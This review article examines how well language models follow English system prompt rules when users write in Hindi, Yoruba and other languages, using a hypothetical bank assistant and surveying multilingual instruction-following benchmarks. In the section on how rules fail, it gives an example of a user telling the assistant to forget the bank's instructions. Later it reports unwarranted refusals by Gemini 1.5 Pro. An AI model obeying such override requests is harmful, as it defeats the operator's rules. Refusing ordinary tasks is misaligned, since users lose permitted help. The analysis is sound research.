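# How reliably language models follow system prompt rules when users write in other languages

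## System prompt rules and the languages in a conversation

A system prompt is text that a company places before a conversation with a language model to tell the model how to behave. A language model is a program that produces text in response to other text. The same model can run an airline's help desk or a school's homework tool, and much of the difference between the two products is in the system prompt. Companies usually write that prompt once, in English, but their customers write in whatever language they speak. In the past few years, researchers have started to measure whether models follow English rules less reliably in those conversations, and by how much.

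A hypothetical bank has customers in Britain, India and Nigeria, who write to its assistant in English, Hindi and Yoruba. The assistant's English system prompt contains three rules: "never give investment advice", "keep answers under 80 words" and "answer only about our products". The 80-word limit is a verifiable instruction, because a program can check it by counting words, without understanding the reply. But a person or a second model has to judge whether "many customers your age choose our equity fund" amounts to investment advice.

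### Who writes the prompt, and what gives it force

A model receives a conversation as one long sequence of text, with markers that show where each message begins and what type it is. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) lists four types: the system message, which only the application's developer can supply; the user's messages; the model's own earlier replies; and the output of tools such as a web search. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave, calls the developer an operator, meaning a company or individual that reaches the model through a programming interface, typically to build a product. Operators often do not follow conversations as they happen, so at the bank nobody reads the Yoruba reply before the customer does, and perhaps nobody on the product team can read Yoruba.

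Unless the bank adds software that cuts replies off at eighty words, the limit works only as far as training has made the model follow text in the system prompt. Wallace and colleagues at the AI company OpenAI argued in 2024 that models often gave a developer's prompt no more weight than text from users or strangers. They proposed training models on an instruction hierarchy in which system prompt instructions override user instructions, which override text that tools return. One of their training examples is a budgeting chatbot, similar to the bank's assistant, whose prompt forbids professional financial advice.

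The hierarchy settles conflicts, and a change of language does not in itself create one. If a prompt sets up a car-sales chatbot and the user asks it to speak Spanish, Wallace and colleagues treat the request as aligned with the prompt, so the model should switch. Likewise, a customer who asks the bank for an answer in Hindi breaks none of the bank's rules, and all of those rules should still apply to the Hindi reply.

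OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* gave the developer's message precedence over the user's when the two conflict. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a fuller version, a "chain of command" that gives each instruction a level of authority. OpenAI concedes there that its production models do not yet fully match the Model Spec. Anthropic also wants Claude to side with the operator in genuine conflicts, but with exceptions. Regardless of the system prompt, Claude should refer a user to emergency services or give basic safety information when a life is at risk. If a customer writes to the bank in despair and Claude replies with a crisis line, it is doing what Anthropic intends, so a fair test of "answer only about our products" would not count that reply as a failure.

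### Four languages in one conversation

Four things in a conversation with the bank's assistant can each be in a different language: the rule, the user's message, any document the user supplies, and the reply. The response language is the one the model should answer in. A customer in Ibadan might paste in an English loan agreement, ask about it in Yoruba and expect a Yoruba answer, while the system prompt is in English. *Disentangling Language Roles in Multilingual LLM Task Execution* (Zhan, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an employee who writes instructions in Spanish, supplies an English email thread and wants a Chinese summary for colleagues in China. The paper has only three roles (instruction, content and response) because its tests use no system prompt. When an operator writes the rule and a user makes the request, the instruction role splits in two.

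The response language usually matches the user's message, though the task can change that. *OLA* (2026) tests models on conversations that mix Korean and English. It separates requests to summarise or explain a text, which users want answered in the language of the request, from requests to edit or continue it, which require output in the language of the text. Tools add more text to the conversation. *SEATauBench* (2026), a test of customer-service agents in Southeast Asian languages and Mandarin, treats the dialogue, the tool descriptions, and the policy with its database as three separate parts to translate.

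With documents and tools left aside, the bank could end up in any of these arrangements:

| Arrangement | Rule | User's message and reply | At the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| All English | English | English | A customer in Leeds asks about a savings account |
| All translated | Hindi | Hindi | The bank keeps a separate Hindi prompt for Hindi speakers |
| **English rule, non-English user (what operators mostly run)** | English | Hindi or Yoruba | One English prompt serves everybody |
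| Translated rule, English user | Hindi | English | An English speaker reaches the assistant with the Hindi prompt |

The last two rows are mixed-language settings: the rule is in one language and the user's message or the reply is in another.

The evidence that system prompt rules are usually in English when users write in other languages is indirect. For *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty collected 57,640 different prompts that programmers had built into software on GitHub, a site for sharing code. English accounts for 84.66% of the cases whose language they could identify, while Hindi, which has hundreds of millions of speakers, appears fewer than 100 times. The prompts are written in 62 languages but mention 152, including English, for instance when telling the model to translate something into Afrikaans. The collection leaves out closed-source and enterprise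 software, which is where a real bank's prompt would be, and it doesn't show what languages the users speak. Operators also have a practical reason to use English. *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (2025) notes that an English system prompt saves them from having to match the prompt to every language.

Most published tests translate the whole prompt. *MAXIFE* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) includes both fully translated and cross-lingual tests. In one fully translated item, the request for a song protesting a teacher's unreasonable behaviour is in Zulu, and so are the rules for the reply: the first sentence must match the last, every paragraph must open with a certain formatting mark, and the length must be between 60 and 80 words. The cross-lingual version puts all of this in English and adds a sentence requesting a reply in Zulu. That is closer to the bank's situation, but the request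 for the song is now in English too, whereas a Zulu-speaking customer would write it in Zulu.

Few operators would translate their system prompt rules for users who write in English, but doing so lets an experimenter change the language of a rule without changing the rest of the conversation. *Imperative Interference* (2026), for example, translates the system prompt of the programming assistant Claude Code and keeps the user's messages in English.

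### Rates and gaps

The adherence rate is the share of test cases in which the model's reply obeys the rule under test. If the bank puts 200 Hindi questions to its assistant and 170 of the replies stay under 80 words, the adherence rate for that rule in Hindi is 85%. Liu and colleagues account for partial compliance by scoring each instruction from 0 to 1. Their Loose Score is the average of these scores, and their Strict Score is the average after changing every score below 1 to 0. Four instructions with scores of 1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0 produce a Loose Score of 50% and a Strict Score of 25%. Only the Strict Score is an adherence rate, because it counts only instructions that were followed fully. It suits rules such as a bank's ban on giving investment advice, where partial compliance is of little use.

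The cross-lingual gap is the difference in adherence rate, in percentage points, between English and another language on matched tests. Matched tests use the same questions and the same rule in both languages. Otherwise, if the Yoruba questions were harder, the effect of their difficulty would be mistaken for an effect of the language.

Suppose the bank's assistant obeys the investment rule in 90% of English cases and 72% of Yoruba cases. The cross-lingual gap is 18 percentage points, which is a relative fall of 20% because 18 is a fifth of 90. The share of replies that break the rule rises from 10% to 28%, nearly three times as many. These three measures describe the same data but give readers different impressions, and figures from two studies are comparable only in the same unit.

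### What "low-resource" means

Reports of such gaps often mention how well resourced the language is. A low-resource language, such as Yoruba or Zulu, has little text and few tools available for training models. *The Zeno's Paradox of `Low-Resource' Languages* (2024), a survey of 150 papers, found that the label refers to four different aspects of a language and recommends naming the missing resource. *NaijaNLP* (2025), a survey of Nigerian languages, puts over 90% of the world's 7,170 languages in the category and argues that dividing languages into only high- and low-resource hides differences among them, such as in word structure, the use of accents and other marks, and the tools available.

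Two finer scales help in reading the evidence. *The State and Fate of Linguistic Diversity and Inclusion* (Joshi, Santy and colleagues, 2020) sorts languages into six classes, from 0 to 5, by how much labelled and unlabelled data they have. It measures labelled data (text annotated with what a program should learn) by the number of datasets in two large catalogues, and unlabelled data by the number of Wikipedia pages. Class 5 has seven languages, including English, Spanish and Japanese. Languages in class 2, such as Zulu, have a small set of labelled data, and the 2,191 languages in class 0 have almost no data of either type. Liu and colleagues sort languages into three levels, high, medium and low. They consider a language's speakers, its online presence, the maturity of its software tools and how far it can borrow resources from related languages, with adjustments after advice from linguists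 and native speakers.

A language's number of speakers does not reliably predict its place on either scale. Liu and colleagues rate Portuguese as high-resource, largely because of its share of the web, and Hindi as medium, though Hindi has more speakers. The two scales also do not match exactly. Joshi and colleagues put Korean in class 4, one step below the top, while Liu and colleagues rate it as only medium. Hindi belongs somewhere in the middle and Yoruba near the bottom, so the bank would learn little about either from a single result for all "non-English users".

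### Three ways for a rule to fail

If a customer asks in Yoruba whether she should move her savings into shares and the assistant recommends a fund, it has broken the rule against investment advice. A reader can't tell why from the reply alone, and there are at least three possible reasons.

The model may have misread the message or the rule. With an English prompt, it probably understood the rule but failed to recognise the Yoruba message as a request for investment advice. With a translated prompt, the translation may have made the rule less clear. Some rules are also ambiguous from the start, but this causes no trouble until a user writes in another language. Anthropic gives the example of an operator who asks for replies "only in formal English" and a user who then writes in French. The operator may have wanted English regardless of the user's language, or may have wanted formality and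 not thought about French speakers.

Alternatively, the model may understand the rule but be unable to follow it in the reply language. It may not know enough Yoruba to decline politely and point to a product page, or it may aim for 80 words and overshoot because it controls length less well in Yoruba than in English. Zhan and colleagues try to catch such failures by scoring each reply on three points: whether the meaning is right, whether the reply is in the required language, and whether it meets explicit constraints such as a banned word. A Chinese reply that gives a room number as "Room 327" fails the language check because "Room" is English, though "327" alone would pass. A reply must pass on all three points to succeed overall, but the separate scores help to distinguish a model that misunderstood the task from one that understood it but couldn't carry it out in Chinese.

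The user may instead have persuaded the model to ignore the rule. Suppose the customer tells the assistant, in Yoruba, to forget what the bank told it and name the fund it would buy. The model knows enough Yoruba to refuse, but it gives the later instruction more weight. Moon, Hwang and Jung (2026), in *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs*, distinguish following an instruction from following the right one when sources conflict. Priority under the hierarchy depends on who gave an instruction, so its language should make no difference. A user can also override a rule without bad intent, as when a customer who doesn't know about the 80-word limit asks for "a full explanation, as long as you like".

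Different kinds of study test for different failures. Benchmarks that translate the whole prompt usually contain no conflict between user and operator, so they don't test whether a user's instructions override the operator's. They also can't separate misreading a rule from failing to carry it out, because the language of the rule and the language of the reply change together. Experiments that vary the two languages separately can distinguish these two failures. Changing only the rule's language mainly tests whether the model reads the rule correctly, while changing only the reply language mainly tests whether it can carry the rule out. To isolate overriding, Moon and colleagues run each task with and without a contradictory instruction from a lower-ranked source and compare the scores, so that they don't mistake a model's general weakness in a language for disobedience.

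## Benchmarks that translate the whole prompt

Much of the evidence on rule-following outside English comes from translations and adaptations of one English test, IFEval, which Zhou and colleagues published in 2023. Each of its 541 prompts includes at least one instruction that a short program can check. A prompt might ask for an advertisement of more than 150 words, or one with no commas. About half of the prompts have a single instruction of this kind, and the rest have two or more.

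Four research groups have taken this kind of test into other languages. He, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-IF*, turned the prompts into three-turn conversations. In one, the user asks for a funny advertisement for a divorce lawyer, then asks for it to end with an exact phrase, then asks for it to include three keywords. The model Llama 3.1 405B wrote the extra turns and translated everything, and human annotators rewrote about 15% of the translations. Zeng, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Marco-Bench-MIF*, had professional translators correct Google Translate's output. They then localised the prompts by adapting names, customs and constraints to the target language.

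For *M-IFEval* (Dussolle, Cardeña Díaz and colleagues, 2025), a native speaker of each language prepared new prompts instead of translating IFEval's. They dropped instructions that made no sense in that language and added some that make sense only there, such as avoiding katakana, a Japanese script.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) designed *XIFBench* to test rules that a program cannot check. They took 93 instructions from existing English test sets and produced 465 harder versions by adding one to five constraints to each. The constraints concern content, style, situation (such as a role the model should play), format, or numbers. GPT-4o answers yes-or-no questions about every reply, such as whether each section has at most two sentences. The questions are in English whatever the language of the reply.

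| Study | Languages | Test items | Models | Checked by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | English, French, Russian, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish, Chinese | 4,501 three-turn conversations in all | 14 | Program |
| Dussolle and colleagues | French, Japanese, Spanish, set beside English IFEval | 235, 172 and 115 prompts | 8 | Program |
| Zeng and colleagues | 30, including English, Arabic, Swahili and Yoruba | 541 prompts per language | More than 20 | Program |
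| Li and colleagues | English, Chinese, Russian, Arabic, Hindi, Swahili | 558 instructions per language | 9 | GPT-4o |

The scores in these studies are not all the same quantity. Under strict scoring, the program checks the reply exactly as the model wrote it. Under loose scoring, it also tries tidied versions, for example without formatting marks, and accepts the reply if any version passes. If a reply has to end with "call us today" and the model sets the phrase in bold, the text really ends in two asterisks, so it fails strictly and passes loosely. (Liu and colleagues' Loose Score, which gives credit for partial compliance, is something else.)

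Researchers can also score each instruction separately or score the whole prompt, which passes only if the model follows every instruction. A model that follows each of three instructions 90% of the time will follow all three only about 73% of the time, if its failures are independent. Zeng and colleagues, like He and colleagues, average four scores: strict and loose scores for single instructions, and strict and loose scores for whole prompts (or whole conversations, when there are several turns). That average is lower than the adherence rate for a single rule. Dussolle and colleagues' main figures are strict scores for single instructions, so they give the share of instructions that the model followed.

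### Scores by language

Zeng and colleagues cover the most languages and report a gap of 25–35% between high- and low-resource languages, but whether that range is accurate depends on the model.

| Model | English | German | Swahili | Nepali | Kazakh | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 90.3 | 84.4 | 81.3 | 80.2 | 75.6 | 62.3 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 84.2 | 79.3 | 78.8 | 74.8 | 59.1 |
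| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5 | 82.3 | 73.3 | 73.8 | 64.2 | 37.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 73.7 | 63.6 | 32.9 | 43.5 | 35.7 | 19.8 |
| Average of all models | 76.2 | 70.7 | 49.7 | 50.0 | 44.8 | 29.2 |

The average score across all models falls by 26 to 31 points between English and Swahili, Nepali or Kazakh, but many of those models are small. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model in the study, the gap is 9 points in Swahili, 10 in Nepali and 15 in Kazakh. Only its gap in Yoruba, at 28 points, falls in the range the paper gives. Zeng and colleagues write that even this model scores 50–60% in Yoruba, Nepali and Kazakh, but their table contradicts this for all three languages. An operator who uses a strong model and relies on the headline figure would therefore expect far too large a gap for Nepali-speaking customers, though perhaps not for Yoruba-speaking ones.

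Li and colleagues also found that the size of the drop depended on the model, with steeper falls among the weakest models. The figures below are the share of instructions for which the reply met every requirement.

| Model | English | Chinese | Russian | Arabic | Hindi | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 78.1 | 76.7 | 77.0 | 75.8 | 71.7 | 69.2 |
| GPT-4o | 76.9 | 73.3 | 74.2 | 69.2 | 73.8 | 65.6 |
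| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 66.1 | 53.0 | 61.6 | 46.1 | 43.5 | 40.1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70.9 | 48.9 | 58.2 | 40.2 | 42.7 | 34.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 67.7 | 63.3 | 64.9 | 57.2 | 51.3 | 10.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 59.9 | 57.3 | 52.3 | 41.0 | 21.1 | 1.1 |

These gaps are large in part because a reply counts only if it meets all its requirements. Scored that way, GPT-4o's replies show a gap of more than 11 points between English and Swahili. Scored by single requirements, the same replies meet 93.6% in English and 90.8% in Swahili, a gap of under 3 points. Both figures are relevant to the bank's assistant, which has three rules to follow at once. The smaller gap is closer to how much more often a given rule fails, and the larger one to how much more often a customer receives a reply that breaks at least one rule.

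The size of a model's language gap evidently depends on the benchmark. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leads in Zeng and colleagues' test, where it loses 9 points in Swahili. In Li and colleagues' test, it trails GPT-4o and Gemini even in English, and the share of single requirements it meets falls by 14.6 points in Swahili. The tests use different kinds of rule, and Li and colleagues use another model to judge responses, while Zeng and colleagues use a program. These differences might explain the conflicting results, but neither paper establishes the cause.

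Models may follow instructions in well-resourced European languages as reliably as in English. Dussolle and colleagues found that five of their eight models scored higher in Spanish than in English. OpenAI's o1 followed 92.7% of the Spanish instructions, 91.3% of the French ones and 86.7% of the English ones. I would not conclude from this that models follow Spanish instructions better, because the English prompts were different and the Spanish set has only 137 instructions, so o1's lead amounts to about eight of them. Every model scored lower in Japanese, with o1 at 75.7% and Claude Sonnet at 77.0%.

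### Over three turns

A system prompt has to hold for a whole conversation, and most of these tests stop after a single reply. He and colleagues did measure later turns, with models from 2024. Instructions from earlier turns stay in force, so a ban on commas in the first turn still applies to the third reply, and the researchers removed conversations in which one turn contradicted another. Averaging their published scores over all 14 models gives the following:

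| Language | First turn | Third turn | Gap to English, first turn | Gap to English, third turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 84.5 | 68.6 | | |
| Spanish | 83.1 | 63.1 | 1.4 | 5.5 |
| Portuguese | 82.0 | 62.8 | 2.5 | 5.8 |
| Italian | 81.9 | 63.3 | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| French | 81.3 | 64.1 | 3.2 | 4.5 |
| Chinese | 76.9 | 58.9 | 7.6 | 9.7 |
| Russian | 76.5 | 49.2 | 8.0 | 19.4 |
| Hindi | 74.2 | 56.3 | 10.3 | 12.3 |

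Scores fall over the turns in every language, and the gap between English and each of the other seven widens. The change is clearest in the strongest models. In the first turn, o1-preview scored lower in English (85.6%) than in French, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish or Chinese. By the third turn, English was its best language, at 77.3%, and English was also the best language for every other model of the 14 tested. A single-turn test can therefore miss a gap that appears in longer conversations.

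Part of the decline comes from models breaking rules that they had followed earlier. To measure this, He and colleagues use the instruction forgetting ratio, which is the percentage of instructions obeyed in one turn that a model disobeyed in a later one. Larger Llama models forgot less than smaller ones, and the Gemini 1.5 models forgot most. Models also sometimes return to obeying instructions they had broken. OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini, which reason privately before they reply, did so for about a quarter of those instructions. The researchers did not break these two measures down by language in their main results, so it remains unclear whether models forget faster in Hindi or find each new instruction harder in that language.

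The Russian figure may be unreliable. Between the first and second turns, o1-preview's score fell by 20 points in Russian and by 2 in English. He et al. think the models probably had too little Russian training data, but that doesn't fit well with the first-turn score, which was higher in Russian than in Hindi, or with Li et al.'s finding that GPT-4o met 92.7% of requirements in Russian and 93.6% in English. Errors in Russian were especially common for instructions about how a reply must begin or end. A mistake in translating those instructions, or in the program that checks them, would also lower the score.

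### Which rules lose most

Some rules are hard in every language, and others are hard mainly outside English. Only the second sort produces a cross-lingual gap.

In every language that He and colleagues tested, models had high error rates on length limits and on instructions to combine things in one reply. Keyword rules caused fewer errors. In Zeng and colleagues' test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 59.7% of the word-count instructions, averaged over languages, while Llama 3.1 8B, a small model that did far worse overall, passed 68.8%. Skill in a language can't explain that order, but the models' usual reply length might, since a model that tends to write long replies will often meet a minimum even if it ignores the instruction. The bank's 80-word limit is therefore likely to cause trouble in English too.

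Li and colleagues compared three models by type of constraint. As the language became less well resourced, compliance fell least for rules on format and numbers, moderately for content rules, and most for style and situation rules, which set a tone or an assumed role. The differences between types were small for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest of the three models, larger for Qwen 2.5 72B, and largest for GLM-4 9B, the smallest.

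System prompts are full of rules about tone and role ("you are a friendly adviser at a bank"), which benchmarks derived from IFEval mostly leave out because a program can't check them. If Li and colleagues are right, those benchmarks understate the gap for the rules that operators care about. But a model acting as judge is also most likely to err on tone. Two human annotators agreed with GPT-4o's verdicts on 95.8% of English requirements and 92.3% of Swahili ones. Agreement was high in both languages, but disagreement was almost twice as frequent in Swahili. The researchers published agreement by language but not by type of constraint. If GPT-4o errs more when judging Swahili tone than Swahili bullet points, some of the measured loss comes from its judging errors.

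Models seem to follow format rules less reliably when the rules concern individual letters. Dussolle and colleagues found that the ten instructions with the lowest scores were each specific to one language. On average, the models avoided "œ" and "ç" in French in 60.2% of cases and katakana in Japanese in 14.3%. No model ever used the Spanish letter "ñ" exactly as often as the prompt required. Models may control single characters badly because they process text in chunks that often hold several characters. The researchers suggest testing this explanation with models that process smaller units.

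The paper contrasts these failures with high scores for English instructions such as using the letter "c" at least 60 times. That comparison is unfair to Spanish because the Spanish instructions require an exact number, which is harder to hit than a minimum. The models did well, however, on some language-specific rules, such as adding the accents to a French text and placing Spanish question marks.

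Rules about characters, such as a ban on katakana, account for most of o1's Japanese deficit. With the Japanese-only instructions included, o1 scored 11 points lower in Japanese than in English. On the instructions shared with the original English test, it scored 84.8%, about 2 points below its English result. For Claude Sonnet, the gap shrinks from 11 points to 7. Few operators ban katakana, so the smaller gaps are the relevant ones for most of them.

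Li and colleagues added constraints one at a time and found that, in every language, replies met all of them less often with each addition. The decline was slightly steeper in the medium- and low-resource languages. Gemini 2.0 Flash still did acceptably with five added constraints, while Qwen 2.5 72B and GLM-4 9B failed most of the time in Swahili. A long system prompt therefore probably reduces compliance more in Swahili than in English, at least with a weaker model.

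### Gaps that come from the test

A model can follow an instruction in Hindi and still fail the test because the translator or the checking program made a mistake. It can also appear weaker in Hindi because the Hindi test contains different instructions. Both problems show up as a performance gap between languages.

Letter case is the clearest example. Chinese, Japanese, Arabic and Hindi have no capital letters, so "answer in capitals" has no meaning in them. He and colleagues left such instructions untranslated for some languages, Dussolle and colleagues dropped them for Japanese, Li and colleagues excluded them from the start, and Zeng and colleagues modified them. Dropping them from only one language is reasonable, but the test sets then no longer match. Suppose an English set has 100 instructions, 20 of them about capitals, and the Japanese set has only the other 80. If a model follows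 95% of the capitals instructions and 80% of the rest in both languages, it scores 83% in English and 80% in Japanese. The results show a 3-point gap even though the model did equally well on the instructions the two sets share.

Modifying the instruction also causes problems. Zeng and colleagues report that all models did 12–15 points worse on letter-case tasks in Arabic than in Chinese, and they attribute this to a weakness in handling scripts. But neither script has letter case, so the scores must come from whatever replaced the original instruction, and the replacements may not have been equally difficult. The paper also lists Greek as a script to which capitalisation does not apply, though Greek has capitals.

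A program can count English words by splitting a text at the spaces, but Chinese and Japanese have no spaces between words, so a Chinese paragraph would count as a handful of words. He and colleagues' program counts each Chinese character as a word instead, so 银行, the word for "bank", counts twice. Their Chinese prompt for the lawyer's advertisement sets a minimum of more than 150 characters where the English one sets a minimum of more than 150 words. The Chinese minimum is easier to reach, because 150 English words usually take well over 150 characters in Chinese. An upper limit of 80 characters would be much tighter than the bank's limit of 80 words. Thai also has no spaces between words, and its letters don't stand for whole syllables or words as Chinese characters do. A program needs a dictionary or a statistical tool to divide a Thai text into words, and two such tools may count 78 words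 and 83 words in the same reply.

Counting sentences raises the same difficulty. Hindi sentences end with an upright stroke, so a program that looks for full stops will count a long Hindi reply as one sentence. He et al. account for this, but they also list the comma as a sentence separator in Chinese. A program that followed them would count more sentences than a Chinese reader does, and could fail a reply that kept to "no more than three sentences".

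Keywords cause the most trouble in languages where words change their endings. One item in IFEval's style requires the word "sneaker" at least ten times, and Zeng and colleagues found that translated keywords in such items often needed correction by hand. In Russian, sneakers are кроссовки as the subject of a sentence, but "a pair of sneakers" needs кроссовок and "in sneakers" needs кроссовках. A good Russian story might mention the shoes twelve times but use the form кроссовки only four times. A program that searches for that exact form would fail the story, while an English story that used both "sneaker" and "sneakers" would pass because "sneakers" contains "sneaker". A localiser could have the program accept every form, or could change the keyword to пальто ("coat"), which has the same form in every case.

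How much do such repairs matter? Zeng and colleagues prepared a localised version and a purely machine-translated version in five languages, and they conclude that machine-translated items understate accuracy by 7–22%. Their tables give a much smaller and less regular difference. These are the averages over all models:

| Language | Whole prompts, localised | Whole prompts, machine-translated | Single instructions, localised | Single instructions, machine-translated |
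|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 51.3 | 48.8 | 72.8 | 71.0 |
| Chinese | 55.2 | 53.6 | 76.3 | 74.9 |
| Spanish | 63.3 | 64.6 | 81.4 | 73.7 |
| Malay | 56.3 | 57.4 | 67.1 | 68.1 |
| Yoruba | 22.1 | 19.8 | 36.3 | 34.2 |

Localisation raised scores by 1 to 3 points in Arabic, Chinese and Yoruba and lowered them by about 1 point in Malay. The largest gain, nearly 8 points, was for single instructions in Spanish, but whole-prompt scores in Spanish fell slightly. Translation quality alone doesn't easily explain why one rose and the other fell. Results also varied by model. On whole prompts in Yoruba, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 7.1 points higher with the localised version, which is the example highlighted in the paper, while GPT-4o scored 5.1 points lower. I think the direction of the finding is plausible for Arabic, Chinese and Yoruba, but the figure of 7–22% is unsupported.

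Localised items also have a drawback, because they match the English ones less closely. Zeng and colleagues give the example of a story about a child who celebrates Thanksgiving. Their Indian version is about Diwali and also asks for the lighting of lamps and the sharing of sweets, which have no counterpart in the original. The prompt is more natural for an Indian reader but no longer quite the same task.

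Even a carefully prepared set can contain unnoticed faults. In Zeng and colleagues' results, GPT-4o scores 73.0% in Polish, 79.3% in Swahili and 78.8% in Nepali. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini also score lower in Polish than in the other two languages. It would be strange for three models from two companies to be worse at Polish, which has far more text online than Swahili or Nepali. A fault in the Polish prompts, or in the program that checks the replies, seems likelier to me, although nobody appears to have looked for one. If there is a fault, an operator who relied on these scores would worry more about Polish than about Swahili or Nepali without good reason.

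Checking programs can also pass replies that they should fail. When a user asked Gemini 1.5 Pro to put a poem in capital letters, the model refused, in capitals. Such a reply, as He and colleagues point out, still satisfies the instruction about letters. They found 357 unwarranted refusals among Gemini's 4,501 conversations. Similarly, Zeng and colleagues mark as correct a Swahili "joke" that, in their own translation, proposes to "merge the misfortunes of Saturday and Thursday". The prompt asked for Swahili, and the reply is more or less in Swahili. Such errors hide gaps between languages, because a model that writes nonsense in a low-resource language can still score points for form.

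### Results from 2026

The models in these four benchmarks date from 2024 and early 2025 and are several generations old. Newer tests exist, but most benchmarks of verifiable instructions still centre on English, according to *MM-IFEval-Pro* (2026), a Chinese and English test with images. *IndicIFEval* (2026) covers 14 languages of India and its neighbours, with about 800 human-checked items in each. Some items are translated to allow comparison with English, and others are built from local material to make the constraints more natural. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) extends multilingual multi-turn tests to spoken conversation, where a model can also miss a rule by mishearing it.

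*IFMTBench* (2026) gives models texts to translate, with constraints on the translation. Each task exists in seven versions that differ only in the language of the instructions, while the text and the target language stay the same. A model's scores in its best and worst instruction languages differed by 5.4 points on average. Scores for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro varied by 3.3% in relative terms, and by 1.2% when a task combined several constraints. Scores for Qwen3.5 0.8B, a very small model, varied by 26.9%, and by 53.8% with several constraints.

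So for a large model from early 2026, the language of the instruction made little difference on this task. I think this is good evidence that strong models now read rules about equally well in those seven languages. However, translation is a narrow task, and the output language never changes, so the result doesn't show whether Gemini writes Yoruba well enough to follow a rule. The contrast with the small Qwen model also matters because some operators choose small models to save money.

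### Translated rules in the user's message

Unlike the bank's rules, which are in English in the system prompt, the rules in these benchmarks are in the user's language and usually appear in the user's message, next to the request. He et al., for instance, ran the models with the default system prompts that developers recommend and put the instructions being tested in the user's turns.

Translating the prompt probably makes the gap larger than the bank should expect, because with an English prompt the model can't misread a Yoruba rule. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 28-point gap in Zeng and colleagues' Yoruba test may combine misread rules, failures to carry out rules the model understood, and any errors introduced by the translators or the checking program. The published scores can't be used to separate these causes.

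The position of the rule may have the opposite effect. When a user writes "in under 80 words, please", the request is in the latest message and in the language of the conversation, while the bank's limit may be several turns back, in another language, in a message the customer has never seen. Fully translated benchmarks don't test whether a model can apply an English rule to a Yoruba question, so the bank's gap could be smaller or larger than the one these studies found.

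## Experiments that vary the language of the rule and of the reply separately

A few research groups have changed the language of the rule or of the reply while holding the other fixed, to find out whether models misread rules or fail to carry them out. But most of their experiments don't put the rule in a system prompt, and the rest mostly measure something other than whether the model follows the rule.

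### Instruction, text and reply in every combination

Zhan and colleagues built MTM-Bench, the most complete of these experiments. They wrote 90 short tasks in which the instruction, the text to work on and the required reply can each be in English, Spanish or Chinese. That makes 27 language combinations per task, or 2,430 items for each model. They tested 20 models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B.

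The tasks come in three types. In the first, the model reads a text that seems to praise a professor but criticises him, then answers a question about the writer's view with yes or no and one brief reason. In the second, it reads an announcement that a seminar will be held online and start an hour later, and must output only the final schedule. In the third, it must describe a change, such as a workshop's move from Room 401 to Room 327, in one sentence. Other items ban a word or specify how the reply must begin. A program checks all these constraints, which resemble the length and format rules in many system prompts.

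The study checks each reply for meaning, language and constraints, and counts it as a joint success if it passes all three checks. On average, 74.5% of replies did. The table gives the lowest and highest average scores, in per cent, when one of the three languages varies and the results are averaged over the other two.

| Language that changes | Joint success | Difference | Constraint obeyed | Difference |
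|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | 70.6 to 81.9 | 11.3 | 87.3 to 88.7 | 1.4 |
| Text | 72.9 to 75.8 | 2.9 | 87.4 to 88.4 | 1.0 |
| Instruction | 73.7 to 75.5 | 1.8 | 86.6 to 89.8 | 3.2 |

Zhan and colleagues conclude that the reply language matters most, and the evidence for this is good when measured by joint success. To test how much the result depended on their choice of tasks, they redrew the 90 tasks at random many times. The difference between reply languages stayed between 8.3 and 15.6 points in 95% of the draws, while the difference between instruction languages stayed between 0.6 and 3.3 points.

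Models obeyed the format rules about equally often in all three languages, in 88.7% of English replies, 87.8% of Chinese ones and 87.3% of Spanish ones. The drop in joint success comes from the scores for meaning and language. The meaning was right in 94.2% of English replies and 85.1% of Chinese ones, and the language was right in 96.5% and 86.0%. Chinese replies were therefore more likely than English ones to give a wrong answer or to contain English words where they shouldn't.

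Part of the loss in meaning may come from the scoring. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged the meaning in two of the three task types. When people checked 1,022 borderline cases, they agreed with the automatic verdict on meaning for 96.1% of the English replies and 89.3% of the Chinese ones.

The instruction's language made the largest difference to obedience, and models obeyed most often when instructions were in Spanish. They obeyed 89.8% of constraints with Spanish instructions, 87.5% with English and 86.6% with Chinese. The reported uncertainty ranges cover joint success, not this score, and a gap of 2 or 3 points could come from how a few instructions were worded in each language.

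These averages also hide an effect of mixing languages. Each reply language matches the rest of the prompt in some combinations and differs from it in others, so the cost of a mismatch disappears in the average. Grouping the combinations by which part differs brings it out:

| Combination | Example | Constraint obeyed | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | All Spanish | 91.0 | 82.9 |
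| Only the instruction differs | English instruction, Spanish text and reply | 88.8 | 79.5 |
| Only the text differs | Spanish instruction and reply, English text | 89.1 | 74.6 |
| Only the reply differs | English instruction and text, Spanish reply | 86.0 | 69.4 |
| All different | English instruction, Chinese text, Spanish reply | 86.4 | 70.5 |

The second row, where only the instruction is in a different language, is closest to the bank's situation. Obedience there is about 2 points lower and joint success about 3 points lower. Obedience falls more, by 5 points, when the reply has to be in a language that appears nowhere else in the conversation. That seldom happens at the bank, because a customer who wants an answer in Spanish will usually have asked in Spanish. The comparison is still loose, because the second row also includes combinations such as a Chinese instruction with an English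 text, and because MTM-Bench has no system prompt, so its instruction contains the request as well as the rule.

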